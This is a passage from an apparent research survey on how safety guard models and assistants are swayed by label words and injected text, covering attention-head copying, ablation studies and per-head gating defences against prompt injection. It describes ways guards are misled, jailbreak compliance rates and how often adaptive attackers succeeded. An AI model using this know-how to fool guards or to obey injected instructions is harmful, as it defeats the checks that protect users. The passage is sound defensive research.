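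Label words can influence a decision without any copying. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) examines models that choose from a fixed set of named options, a design that developers use for content moderation among other tasks. Each option's definition stated the rule for choosing it, and its name carried no information. Even so, the names largely determined the answers of three versions of one such model and of ordinary language models used in the same way. VON, a system that never puts the names into the model's input, gave stable results. The other models had the names of all the options in their input, so the presence of a name alone cannot explain the choice. The meanings the models associated with the names probably mattered more.

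### A guard that reads its own reasoning

If a reasoning guard quotes the email, copying heads could carry words from the quotation into the label. A guard that quotes a hidden instruction has located the text it is meant to detect, so quoting is not in itself an error.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard model that writes its reasoning in fixed stages. It first writes an argument that the request is harmless and then one that it is harmful, each in up to 24 tokens, and compares the two in up to 40. It then writes which side won, "safe" or "unsafe", and finally the label, with a list of phrases from the request that support an "unsafe" verdict.

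The winner and the label agreed in 99.5 per cent of cases. The guard could have copied the winner into the label, or both words could have expressed a judgement it had already formed. Replacing the winner with the opposite word, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would distinguish these explanations.

The link between the reasoning and the label was weaker. Two people read the reasoning for 200 requests and found that the comparison agreed with the label in about 85 per cent of them. In the rest, the label did not follow from the reasoning, so this guard does more than repeat the reasoning's conclusion.

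The quoted phrases cannot have influenced the label in the same output, because ARBITER writes them after the label. Islam and colleagues deleted the phrases from the request, ran the guard again, and report that the verdict depended on them. But deleting a harmful phrase also removes some of the harm, so any competent guard should become less confident that the request is unsafe. The test supports the choice of phrases but doesn't show how the guard used them.

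Most guards that explain themselves have no such training in quoting. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared the verdicts of 18 guards with the evidence for them. The best guard reached an F1 score of 91 per cent on users' requests, where F1 combines the share of unsafe texts that the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Only four of the guards gave explanations. The researchers scored these by their overlap with passages that other models, and in some cases people, had marked as evidence:

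$$\text{TokenF1} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in the explanation} + \text{tokens in the evidence}}$$

All four guards scored between 9 and 15 per cent, so they were much better at labelling texts than at identifying the reason. The low scores also make it unlikely that these guards built their explanations mainly from the decisive passages, though they might have quoted other parts of the text.

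However, the measure penalises long explanations. A 100-token explanation that contains all ten tokens of the evidence scores only $20/110$, or 18 per cent. A guard that paraphrases the evidence correctly may score close to zero. The *TRACE* results therefore show that an explanation is a poor guide to what a guard relied on, but not that the guard ignored the evidence.

### A scoring layer with no word to write

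In an encoder classifier, the margin comes from the scoring layer, applied to the vector $h$ that represents the whole text:

$$m = (w_{\text{injection}} - w_{\text{benign}}) \cdot h + b$$

where training sets the two weight vectors and the constant $b$. The word "safe" can affect the verdict only by changing $h$. It might push the classifier toward "benign" if the word was common in harmless training texts, but then any other word with the same history should do so too. *Unread or Unenforced?* cites an earlier study that found such a bias in guards, in which keywords that went along with certain training labels influenced the verdict. An effect of this kind is a learned association, and weakening copying heads would be the wrong remedy for it.

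Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied the attention heads of a 12-layer DeBERTa encoder that detects prompt injections. They scored each head by multiplying three quantities: how far its output points toward "injection" rather than "benign", how much it contributes to its layer's attention output, and how much that layer contributes to the residual stream. On about 30,000 texts, a third of them attacks, a few heads in the last two layers scored much higher than the rest.

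The most influential head, which is late in the network, pushed toward "injection" on some texts and toward "benign" on others. When it pushed toward "injection", it pushed harder on harmless texts that the detector wrongly flagged (average score 0.13) than on attacks that the detector caught (0.03). What the head responds to is unknown, because the score measures the direction of its output and not the words it draws on.

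Switching off six dominant heads lowered the detector's F1 of about 0.91 by only 0.007 to 0.015, depending on how the researchers chose the heads. In the worst case, the detector missed 273 more of roughly 10,000 attacks. Bouger and colleagues think other heads took over. Their score could also overstate the importance of these heads, and they did not compare the result with removing six random ones. Either way, probably no single head determines this detector's verdict.

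The table sets out what the copying account predicts for each kind of guard.

| Kind of guard | What determines the verdict | Prediction if copying matters | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | The difference between two label logits | A label word in the text raises that label, most visibly in borderline cases | A synonym has the same effect as the label word |
| Reasoning | The label's logits after the guard has written its reasoning | A changed word in the reasoning changes the label | The label stays the same when the word changes |
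| Encoder classifier | A scoring layer applied to one vector | No direct copying of a label, only changes to the vector | None, since copying in the strict sense cannot occur |

### Inside two judges of summaries

The closest causal evidence on generative guards comes from models that rate summaries. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) studied Themis, built on Llama-3-8B, and Prometheus, built on Mistral-7B. Both read an article and a summary and write a rating from 1 to 5. The rating is an ordinary next token, like a generative guard's label.

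The researchers took good summaries and had GPT-4o insert one error into each, such as a wrong name, a wrong date or a misspelling. They kept the pairs in which the error changed the rating. They then patched states from the good summary into the run on the faulty one and measured how much of the original rating came back:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{faulty}}}{X_{\text{good}} - X_{\text{faulty}}}$$

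Here $X$ is a measure of the output, such as the difference between the two ratings' logits. A value of 1 means that the change fully restored the original rating behaviour.

In Themis, which has 32 layers counted from 0, feed-forward blocks in the first few layers registered the error at the faulty word. Attention in layers 13 to 15 then carried that information to the last position. After that, feed-forward blocks contributed most to the rating, which became readable at layer 26. Prometheus was similar, with the rating readable at layer 25, although its final layer partly counteracted it.

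Vasava and Jiang also switched off each of the 1,024 heads in turn. In Themis, 30 per cent of the heads with a clear effect were in layers 10 and 11, almost five times the share an even spread would give. Some of these heads shifted the output toward the lower rating that the error had caused, and others shifted it toward the original rating. Above layer 15, no single head had much effect in either judge.

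This is evidence against one version of the copying account, in which a late attention head finds a label in the text and writes it directly into the verdict. The judges seem to move information about an error to the last position and later turn it into a rating, mainly in feed-forward blocks. The true-or-false verdicts that Ahmad and colleagues studied also depended heavily on a few feed-forward neurons.

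It does not rule out copying at an earlier stage, or by several late heads at once. None of the inserted errors was a rating, so the judges had no planted verdict to copy. Prometheus's prompt contained five worked examples, one for each rating, much as a guard's prompt contains both labels. But the examples were the same for the good and the faulty summary, so exchanging internal states between the two runs would not reveal anything the judge copied from them in both. Switching off heads could reveal such copying, but could not distinguish it from the judge's comparison of the summary with the article.

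The study is also relevant to the first part of Premise 3. Llama-3-8B, which was not trained as a judge, already carried the information to the last position in the same layers as Themis. Its rating became readable at layer 28, compared with layer 26 in Themis, and its early feed-forward blocks had more influence on the last position. Training therefore adjusted an existing route. Guards may likewise inherit circuits from their base models, including the copying heads, although the researchers did not look for these.

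### Decisions already recorded in the text

A verdict in the context can strongly shift a model's decision, at least when the context gives the model reason to rely on it. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three similar past cases, each with a recorded decision. On 65 borderline requests, changing the three recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 41.7 percentage points. If we treat the average rates as the probabilities for a typical request, this is a shift of about 2 to 2.6 logits, not far below the entrainment figure.

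Plain copying does not explain why the effect depended on which past cases were shown. In a later run, the effect was 42.7 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but 9.0 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Both versions contained the same label words in the same format, so a mechanism that responds only to the presence of a word, or to the tokens just before it, should have produced similar shifts. Retrieval heads that pick out the most similar case and carry over its decision would fit better, as would a model that makes sensible use of past decisions by following precedent. The two sets of cases also differed in their facts and in the rules that applied, so similarity may not be the only cause.

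The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were recorded, the model approved the new request 26.2 points less often with cases that deserved approval than with cases that deserved denial, possibly because the request looked weaker beside the deserving cases. In the same way, a guard that reads several emails at once might rate a doubtful one more harshly after a series of harmless ones.

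The models in these tests were general assistants, and the past decisions were legitimate evidence. Other judges have been harder to sway. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests for bandwagon bias, the tendency to side with a stated majority. The stated majority changed 15 in 100 verdicts by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only between 1 and 6 in 100 by five language models from 2026. Guards can also fail for reasons other than copying. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, attributes some wrong verdicts to the guard judging the wrong part of its input.

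### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test needs a guard, texts that differ only in a label word, and a set of copying heads identified without looking at the guard's verdicts. The last condition matters because heads chosen for their effect on the verdict might do something other than copy.

The texts would come in pairs. One version of the email about product safety would use the word "safe" and the other a synonym such as "secure", with people checking that both deserve the same verdict. Other pairs would do the same with "unsafe", and with ordinary words that are not labels. Researchers would measure the margin at the position where the guard writes its verdict and calculate the effect of the label word:

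$$D = m(\text{label word}) - m(\text{synonym})$$

If $D$ is close to zero in a large and varied sample that includes borderline texts, the experiment can stop, because there is no pull toward the label word in the guard to explain.

If there is an effect, the next step is to find the guard's copying heads. Running the guard on repeated random tokens would identify its token induction heads, and the patching test from Feucht and colleagues would identify its concept induction heads. A search like that of Niu and colleagues could find entrainment heads, if it used factual questions and not the guard's verdicts. Researchers would also calculate how much each head changes the logits of both labels when it attends to "safe", since a head that copies most words may not copy this one.

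They would then replace the outputs of these heads with averages and measure $D$ again. The share of the effect that depends on the heads is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{off}}}{D_{\text{on}}}$$

If the label word lowers the margin by 0.8 with the heads on and by 0.2 with them off, the heads' share of the effect is 75 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers should leave $D$ nearly unchanged. Because other heads can compensate, researchers should remove the copying heads together as well as one by one. They should also block only the attention from the verdict position to the label word, to test the direct path while leaving the heads' other functions intact.

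Even a clear result would leave it uncertain whether the word "safe" changed the guard's judgement of the email or only the word it writes. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, offer a way to separate the two. They asked language models whether a response was safe, and trained a simple probe to read the judgement from the model's internal state. When they asked whether the response was unsafe instead, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.480, no better than guessing. It recovered to 0.891 after they removed from the probe the few directions that change with the wording of the instructions, which shows that the judgement was still present even though the required answer had changed.

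If the guard only copies the label, the corrected probe should give the same reading for both versions of each email. If the reading changes with the verdict, the word has affected the judgement itself.

As a second check, researchers could change the labels. If the guard had to answer "A" for safe and "B" for unsafe, a head that copied "safe" from the email would no longer raise the probability of the verdict token, "A". Any effect of direct copying on the verdict should then disappear, while any effect through the guard's judgement should remain. Guards trained to write fixed labels may not follow new ones reliably, so researchers might have to retrain the guard or use a general language model instead.

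## Removing or weakening the copying circuits

Switching off a guard's copying heads could show whether they influence its verdict. A developer who wanted to use such a change in practice would also need the guard to still do its job afterwards (Premise 4). Researchers have removed parts of trained models, trained a model so that it gains nothing from copying, and moved copying into a separate component. These experiments and the ablations of entrainment heads all used general language models, and no published study appears to have repeated any of them on a guard.

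### An early attempt with neurons

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) looked for copying in individual neurons, mostly in feed-forward blocks, rather than in attention heads. They showed models a few words with the number of vowels in each, then asked for the number of vowels in a new word. A wrong answer counted as a copying error if it matched one of the numbers in the examples. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to these errors and set the weights of the largest contributors to zero, removing 1 to 10 per cent of the neurons in one layer.

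The pruned models also did better on tasks unrelated to vowels. With one example in the prompt, OPT-350M's accuracy at capitalizing letters rose from 24 to 51 per cent, while random pruning left it at 23 per cent. GPT-2 Small's accuracy rose from 24 to 53 per cent, though random pruning also raised it to 34 per cent. With two or more examples, GPT-2 Small already did the task almost perfectly, and pruning made no difference. These results come mainly from small, old models and very short prompts, so later work on training is more informative about what copying contributes.

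### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models from scratch with a method called HAPAX. In ordinary training, every token in the text contributes to the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. HAPAX leaves out each token that an induction head could have predicted. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the omitted positions are

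$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

and the loss is the average error over the remaining positions $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In the text "Invoice from Zorvath. Pay Zorvath", HAPAX omits the second "vath" because the pair "Zor", "vath" has occurred before. It keeps the second "Zor" because it follows "Pay", whereas the first "Zor" follows "from".

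Under this rule, whenever the previous token has occurred before, a position counts in training only if the correct token differs from every earlier continuation. Training therefore stops rewarding those continuations and also rewards the model for making them less likely. Consistent with this, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token that would continue the repetition, compared with two in an ordinary model.

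The main models had 1 billion parameters and processed 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX omitted 31.7 per cent. A stricter version omitted 52.5 per cent, because it also left out pairs that merely resembled an earlier pair, such as those that differed only by a space before a word.

To measure copying, the researchers gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated all but the last, and asked for the missing token. At the end of training, accuracy was 66 per cent lower with HAPAX than with ordinary training, and 89 per cent lower with the stricter version. Only one of the 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

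The smaller amount of training signal does not explain the drop. The researchers trained another model for 5,000 steps, omitting the same number of tokens at random, and it scored 93.5 per cent. The ordinary model scored 93.7 per cent and the HAPAX model 13.3. This 86 per cent drop was larger than the one at the end of training, so the HAPAX model apparently regained some copying later.

One reason may be that models need previous-token heads for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a split word. Later heads can then use the output of these heads to match prefixes. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect was small, but the heads that responded most were also among the strongest matching heads in the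 fully trained model.

#### Abilities that survived

The HAPAX model could still learn many tasks from examples. On 34 tasks whose answer is not a word from the question, such as giving a country's capital or a verb's past tense, it averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. In some of these tasks, the correct answer can also appear in one of the examples. When the researchers excluded such examples, the HAPAX model outscored the ordinary one, 22.1 per cent to 15.1. On past tenses, it scored 78.2 per cent and the ordinary model 55.3. Models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

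Function-vector heads and concept heads still formed, which supports the idea that a model can represent a task without strong induction heads. This also limits HAPAX as a defence, because an assistant trained this way could presumably still obey an injected sentence or carry its meaning into a summary.

Training with HAPAX made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, the average error was 3.76 nats with HAPAX, 2.70 with random omission and 2.67 with ordinary training. The HAPAX model typically gave the correct next token about a third of the probability that the ordinarily trained model did. The average errors include the repeated passages that HAPAX had not trained the model to predict.

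Guard developers usually start from an existing model, and HAPAX does not remove the copying heads that model already has. They could apply the HAPAX rule while training the model to be a guard, but Şahin and colleagues only trained models from scratch.

### A separate component for copying

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, made copying easier instead of weakening it. About 60 per cent of the tokens in a commonly used collection of training text have already appeared in the preceding few thousand tokens. An ordinary transformer produces these repeated tokens the same way as new ones, by calculating a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi added a second output component that selects a position in the context and copies the token at that position.

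At each step, the copying component gives every earlier position $\tau$ a weight $\alpha_\tau$, and the weights add up to one. It adds the weights of all positions that hold the same token, which gives a probability for each token in the context. The model then mixes these probabilities with those from the usual component, $p_{\text{LM}}$:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda \sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau = v} \alpha_\tau, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-s)$$

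Here $c$ is the probability that the usual component assigns to a special copy signal, and $s$ allows the copying component to return the prediction to the usual component if nothing in the context fits. Their combination, $\lambda$, is the share of the prediction that comes from explicit copying. The model learns when to copy from ordinary next-token training.

With this component, the rest of the network developed fewer induction heads. Godey and Artzi tested 1.7-billion-parameter models on a random 64-token sequence repeated once, and counted heads with an induction score above 0.3. The Copy-Paste models had 4, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Copying still improved, and most Copy-Paste models predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, while ordinary models got worse as sequences grew longer.

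#### What a defender could inspect

An explicit copying component could let a defender see how much of a prediction is copied and from which passage. This is an inference from the design, since Godey and Artzi did not test prompt injection or guards.

Suppose a guard of this type reads the email about product safety. The table uses invented probabilities, with $\lambda = 0.3$.

| Source of the prediction | "safe" | "unsafe" | Other tokens |
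|---|---|---|---|
| Usual component | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Copying component | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mixture | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Without copying, the verdict would be "unsafe", but the copying component adds 0.21 to the probability of "safe" and changes the verdict. The weights $\alpha_\tau$ would show whether "safe" was copied from the email or from the guard's own instructions. The developer could then set $\lambda$ to zero whenever the guard writes its verdict and still let it copy elsewhere. In an ordinary guard, the same influence would be spread over many heads and layers.

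The email could still have had undue influence even if $\lambda$ were low. Some induction heads remain in the rest of the network, and the usual component can still promote a word they have retrieved. The copying component might also show nothing unusual if an assistant obeyed a hidden instruction without repeating it.

Another of Godey and Artzi's experiments suggests a way to separate quoting from obeying. They trained models to answer questions about a set of documents but prevented the question and answer tokens from attending to the documents in the main network, so only the copying component could reach them. With five irrelevant documents in the set, the models kept 90 to 97 per cent of the accuracy they had with full access. An assistant might be able to quote an invoice number from an email in the same way, without its main network attending to the email. However, each copied word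 would become part of the reply, and the main network would process it there.

The design could also make a model more likely to reproduce injected text, the first risk in Premise 2. Godey and Artzi warn that their models may repeat sensitive material from the input more faithfully. The models would presumably do the same with a planted link.

### Removing heads that support harmful replies

Two studies removed heads from trained chat models to make them refuse harmful requests more often. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue a text. They found heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat whose removal made the model comply less often, and named them continuation heads. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model complied with under this jailbreak.

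| Test set | All heads on | Three continuation heads off | Three random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 520 requests | 16.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench, 100 requests | 26.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct, 100 requests | 58.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

The comparison with random heads makes it unlikely that the effect comes from disturbing the model in general. But the researchers had identified the continuation heads by measuring this same effect on the same test sets, so the table probably overstates how well the method would work on new requests. The absolute change is also modest. On AdvBench, the model complied with about 25 fewer of the 520 requests and still complied with about 58.

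These heads may not be copying heads. Deng and colleagues did not measure whether the heads match a prefix or raise the logit of a word in the context. The heads' name doesn't show whether they copy, because continuing a text plausibly often requires new words.

They also tried to change the balance between continuation heads and safety heads, whose removal made the model comply more often. For each new token, the model ran once normally, once with stronger safety heads and once with stronger continuation heads. The final logits were

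$$z = z_{\text{normal}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{continuation}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this reduced compliance from 36 to 9 per cent on JailbreakBench and from 68 to 7 per cent on MaliciousInstruct. The model's score on a test of following ordinary instructions fell from 72.5 to 61.6 per cent. The same procedure with random heads lowered it to 65.1, so much of the loss came from the procedure rather than the choice of heads. When the researchers trained a version of the model to imitate the adjusted one, compliance stayed low and the instruction score recovered to 71.9 per cent. Further training may therefore repair some of the damage from an intervention on heads.

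Weakening a head may not produce a smaller version of the effect of removing it. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) halved, increased or doubled the output of selected heads, and also adjusted their attention. These changes had weak and inconsistent effects on harmful compliance, even for heads that mattered when removed. Removal reduced harmful compliance much more and kept behaviour on harmless requests close to normal, though the researchers still call it a "coarse edit".

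Deng and colleagues obtained steadier results when they strengthened heads, so the unreliability may depend on the model or the heads. A guard's developer would have to measure the effect at each strength, because halving a head's output may not halve its influence.

Attention would not have been a good guide to which heads to remove. In a separate test, Gautam and colleagues found that jailbreak text drew a similar amount of attention away from the request whether the model complied or refused. Attention Tracker did separate successful prompt injections from ordinary inputs, but the two results concern different attacks, and Attention Tracker selects a few heads while Gautam and colleagues averaged over many.

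### Does a head keep its role in another setting?

A head that matters in one kind of prompt may do something else in another. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested how far the usual evidence for a head's role extends. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Quirke selected heads whose removal damaged performance on a particular type of task, such as arithmetic with clock times. A simple classifier could read task information from the heads' outputs, and restoring those outputs often repaired the damage. Quirke then inserted outputs from one prompt into another to see whether this also transferred the computation.

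One promising head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct turned out to carry general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. It led a set of five heads, and removing them worsened performance by 1.875 nats on clock arithmetic and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring this head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. When Quirke moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. Output from another subtraction prompt raised it more, by 1.338.

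None of the heads in the full test transferred a computation cleanly. That test covered about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and Quirke does not rule out a transferable state in other components.

This objection is weaker against removal than against claims about what a head represents. A defence works if removing the head from a guard reduces the unwanted effect on the texts the guard reads, even if the head's output wouldn't work in another prompt. The standard test for induction heads also uses random tokens, so it depends less on one subject than a search based on clock arithmetic does. Even so, Quirke's results are a reason not to assume that a list of heads from a chat model, or from a test on factual questions, describes what those heads do in a guard. A developer would need to repeat the ablation in the guard itself.

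### Copying by the remaining heads

Removing a few heads may achieve little if many others contribute. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Removing the ten most influential heads together accounted for only 1.6 to 4.4 per cent of the full layer's causal effect. If a guard's attraction to label words were spread as widely, a developer would have to remove so many heads that it would be hard to avoid damaging the guard's other abilities. Self-repair could also offset part of the effect of each removal.

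A developer can select heads for their combined effect, as the searches for entrainment heads did, and then measure the influence of a label word again. If that influence is gone, the number of remaining copying heads does not matter. The developer can also train the model with HAPAX, which does not reward any component for taking over exact copying. But some copying developed even under HAPAX, so neither approach guarantees complete removal.

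Compensation also helps a guard when spare heads take over part of the useful copying, because the guard then loses less of its ability to read a policy. But a change that leaves quotation intact may also have left the unwanted copying intact, so a developer has to test both.

### What a guard would lose

The most serious objection is that a guard needs copying to quote evidence, consult its policy and use the labels in its instructions. The HAPAX experiments tested simple versions of some of these tasks, though not with a guard. Each prompt contained five worked examples.

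| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Give the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Pick out the person named in a text | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Pick out the organisation named in a text | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Answer a question from a passage | 14.5% | 5.4% |
| Label the sentiment of a text | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Label the sentiment when no example has the correct label | 2.7% | 36.8% |

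The first four rows suggest that a guard trained this way would be poor at quoting evidence. The models are small and were not trained as assistants, and the ordinary model also did badly on questions about a passage. HAPAX is a more drastic change than removing a few heads. The losses are still too large to ignore, because picking out a name is easier than finding a hidden instruction in a long email.

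The two rows on sentiment are even more relevant to a verdict. When none of the examples had the correct label, the ordinary model was almost always wrong, probably because it repeated the label it had seen. Premise 3 predicts a similar error for a guard. The HAPAX model avoided some of these errors, but it did worse when the correct label could appear in the examples than when it could not. Its training seems to have made it avoid labels it has seen instead of repeating them.

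In a guard, such a tendency could be just as harmful because, like copy suppression, it could push the verdict on a harmless email about product safety toward "unsafe". The aim should be to make the verdict independent of label words in the email, rather than to weaken copying as much as possible.

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves a similar trade-off for a simplified model with two tasks. Under certain conditions, deleting one head reduces the error on the first task from $t^2$ to zero and raises the error on the second from $t^2$ to $4t^2$, apart from small corrections. These values are consistent with a head whose ideal contribution is zero for the first task and $2t$ for the second, with training settling on $t$ as a compromise. For a guard, the first task might be ignoring a label word in an email, and the second might be finding the same word in a policy. The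 theorem shows that such a conflict is possible but doesn't establish that it occurs in any real guard.

How much a guard would lose if its copying circuits were removed or weakened depends on its design. A guard that only returns a score does not need to reproduce a passage, although it may still need to retrieve information from its policy. If a guard has to show evidence, it could give the numbers of the relevant sentences, and ordinary software could copy those sentences from the email.

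A developer could also remove copying only at the token where the guard writes its verdict. Şahin and colleagues used a similar restriction when they measured individual heads, replacing each head's output only at the last token because a change at every position would also have disrupted the previous-token heads. In a guard, this restriction would leave copying intact while the model reads the policy and writes any quotation before or after the verdict. It is unknown whether the verdict would remain accurate, since the guard may retrieve the relevant part of its policy at that token.

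## Limiting what each head may read by source

Removing a copying head stops it from copying anything, including the policy and labels that a guard needs. Shilov and colleagues instead keep every head and change how much each one attends to text from different sources. With their defence, Heads of Security, a head can keep attending to the user's request while attending less to an email, or the other way round. They tested it on assistants, not guards, but one experiment measured how often an assistant reports an injection, which is close to a guard's job.

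### A gate for each head and source

The software around the assistant labels every token by source. The developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's own output are trusted, and the output of tools is untrusted. The markers that structure the conversation form a third group. Each head has a gate for every pair of labels, so the gate depends on both the token that is attending and the token it attends to. If $c_i$ is the label at position $i$, the head's attention weights become

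$$\tilde a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + \log \sigma(g_{c_i c_j})\right)$$

Training sets $g$, and $\sigma$ maps it to a gate between 0 and 1. The softmax exponentiates each score, so adding the logarithm of the gate to a score multiplies its weight by the gate before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The matrix $W_{OV}$ stays the same, so a copying head still copies whatever it attends to.

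Suppose a head gives the same match score $s$ to one token of the user's request and one token of the hidden sentence, and ignores everything else. Without gates, each token receives half of the attention. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the trusted token receives

$$\frac{1 \times e^{s}}{1 \times e^{s} + 0.1 \times e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.91$$

and the hidden one about 0.09.

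Injected text can still overcome this gate. If the hidden token's match score rises by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, the two tokens again receive equal attention. Ten hidden tokens with the original score would together receive as much attention as the one trusted token.

Only the ratio between the gates matters. Gates of 0.5 and 0.05 would have the same effect as 1 and 0.1, and equal gates would have no effect. If the gate for untrusted text is the higher one, the head attends to that text more than it would without gates.

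### Training only the gates

Shilov and colleagues freeze the model's weights and train only the gates, which all start at the same value and so change nothing at first. They use the preference training described earlier, which teaches a model to favour answers that follow the user over those that follow an injected instruction.

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, and three labels make nine pairs, so the defence needs $80 \times 64 \times 9 = 46{,}080$ gates. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, needs 18,432.

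The two defences used for comparison change far more of the model. *SecAlign* (2024) introduced the same kind of preference training but applied it to the network's weights. The later version tested here trains 349 million parameters for Llama-3.3-70B. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the initial vector of every data token by 90 degrees, so a word in an email starts with a different vector from the same word in an instruction. Shilov and colleagues had to retrain all 21 billion parameters of GPT-OSS-20B to use it.

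### Results against adaptive attackers

An automated attacker that could adapt to a model's responses but could not see inside the model rarely defeated the gates. The table gives the highest success rate any version of this attacker reached on 100 new goals.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

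The 10 per cent came from an attacker trained against the SecAlign version. The attacker trained against the gated model itself reached only 3 per cent, probably because it succeeded so rarely in training that it had little to learn from. A better-trained attacker might therefore exceed 10 per cent.

An attacker with full access to GPT-OSS-20B and its gates needed about three times as much computation to succeed in half of the cases as it did against the undefended or SecAlign versions. With its full computing budget, however, it still achieved 90 per cent of its goals on one of the two benchmarks, compared with 95 per cent against the undefended model. On Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded in 7 of 20 cases against the gates and 6 of 20 against SecAlign, too small a sample to rank the two defences.

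### Costs on ordinary tasks

On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, the gates had little effect on accuracy when the prompt contained five solved examples. SecAlign and ASIDE both lowered accuracy.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | ASIDE | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3% | 16.1% | Not tested | 54.8% |

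The SecAlign version of Llama often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. The model's accuracy rose to 54.0 per cent when each example had its own turn in the conversation, so the failure depends on the layout of the prompt. Shilov and colleagues suspect that training many parameters on a narrow set of single-turn conversations taught the model a shortcut. A guard with the same fault could return a verdict on a worked example in its own prompt.

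The gates reduced performance on AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer agent tasks. With no attack present, Llama-3.3-70B completed 33.7 per cent of the tasks without the gates and 18.3 per cent with them. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed every task in *AgentDyn* so that the agent must read at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. A model that discounts everything in a tool's output may miss that instruction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because SecAlign has a similar aim and raised the completion rate to 41.7 per cent.

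ASIDE was a poor point of comparison on agent tasks. *ASIDE* covers only single-turn use, and Shilov and colleagues had to adapt the method to a reasoning model. The adapted model mostly lost the ability to call tools and completed only 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack.

### One gate for all heads

A simpler defence would reduce attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head. Shilov and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B. The percentages in the first column, calculated from their gate settings, give the weight left to untrusted text relative to trusted text. "Completed" is the share of user tasks the agent finished under attack.

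| Gates | AgentDojo, completed | AgentDojo, attacks succeeded | AgentDyn, completed | AgentDyn, attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% in every head | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| 9% in every head | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| 4% in every head | 22.6% | Under 0.4% | 2.7% | Under 0.4% |
| Learned for each head, lowest learning rate | 64.6% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.9% |
| Learned for each head, highest learning rate | 59.6% | 1.1% | 38.8% | 0.9% |

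Suppressing the tool's output equally in every head can stop almost every attack, but suppression that strong leaves the agent hardly able to do its work. Giving each head its own gate works better for both blocking attacks and completing tasks, which suggests that some heads need to read the tool's output and others can do without most of it.

In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) fine-tuned models with a single table of source biases shared by all heads. They report that at most 0.05 per cent of attacks succeeded on three datasets that the models had not trained on. However, only the injected sentence in each training example was labelled untrusted, while the text around it counted as trusted, so the models never had to extract anything useful from untrusted text. In a real system, an entire email would be untrusted, and they acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate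 text with that label as strongly as an injection. A guard built this way might get very little information from the email it has to judge.

### Resisting an instruction and reporting it

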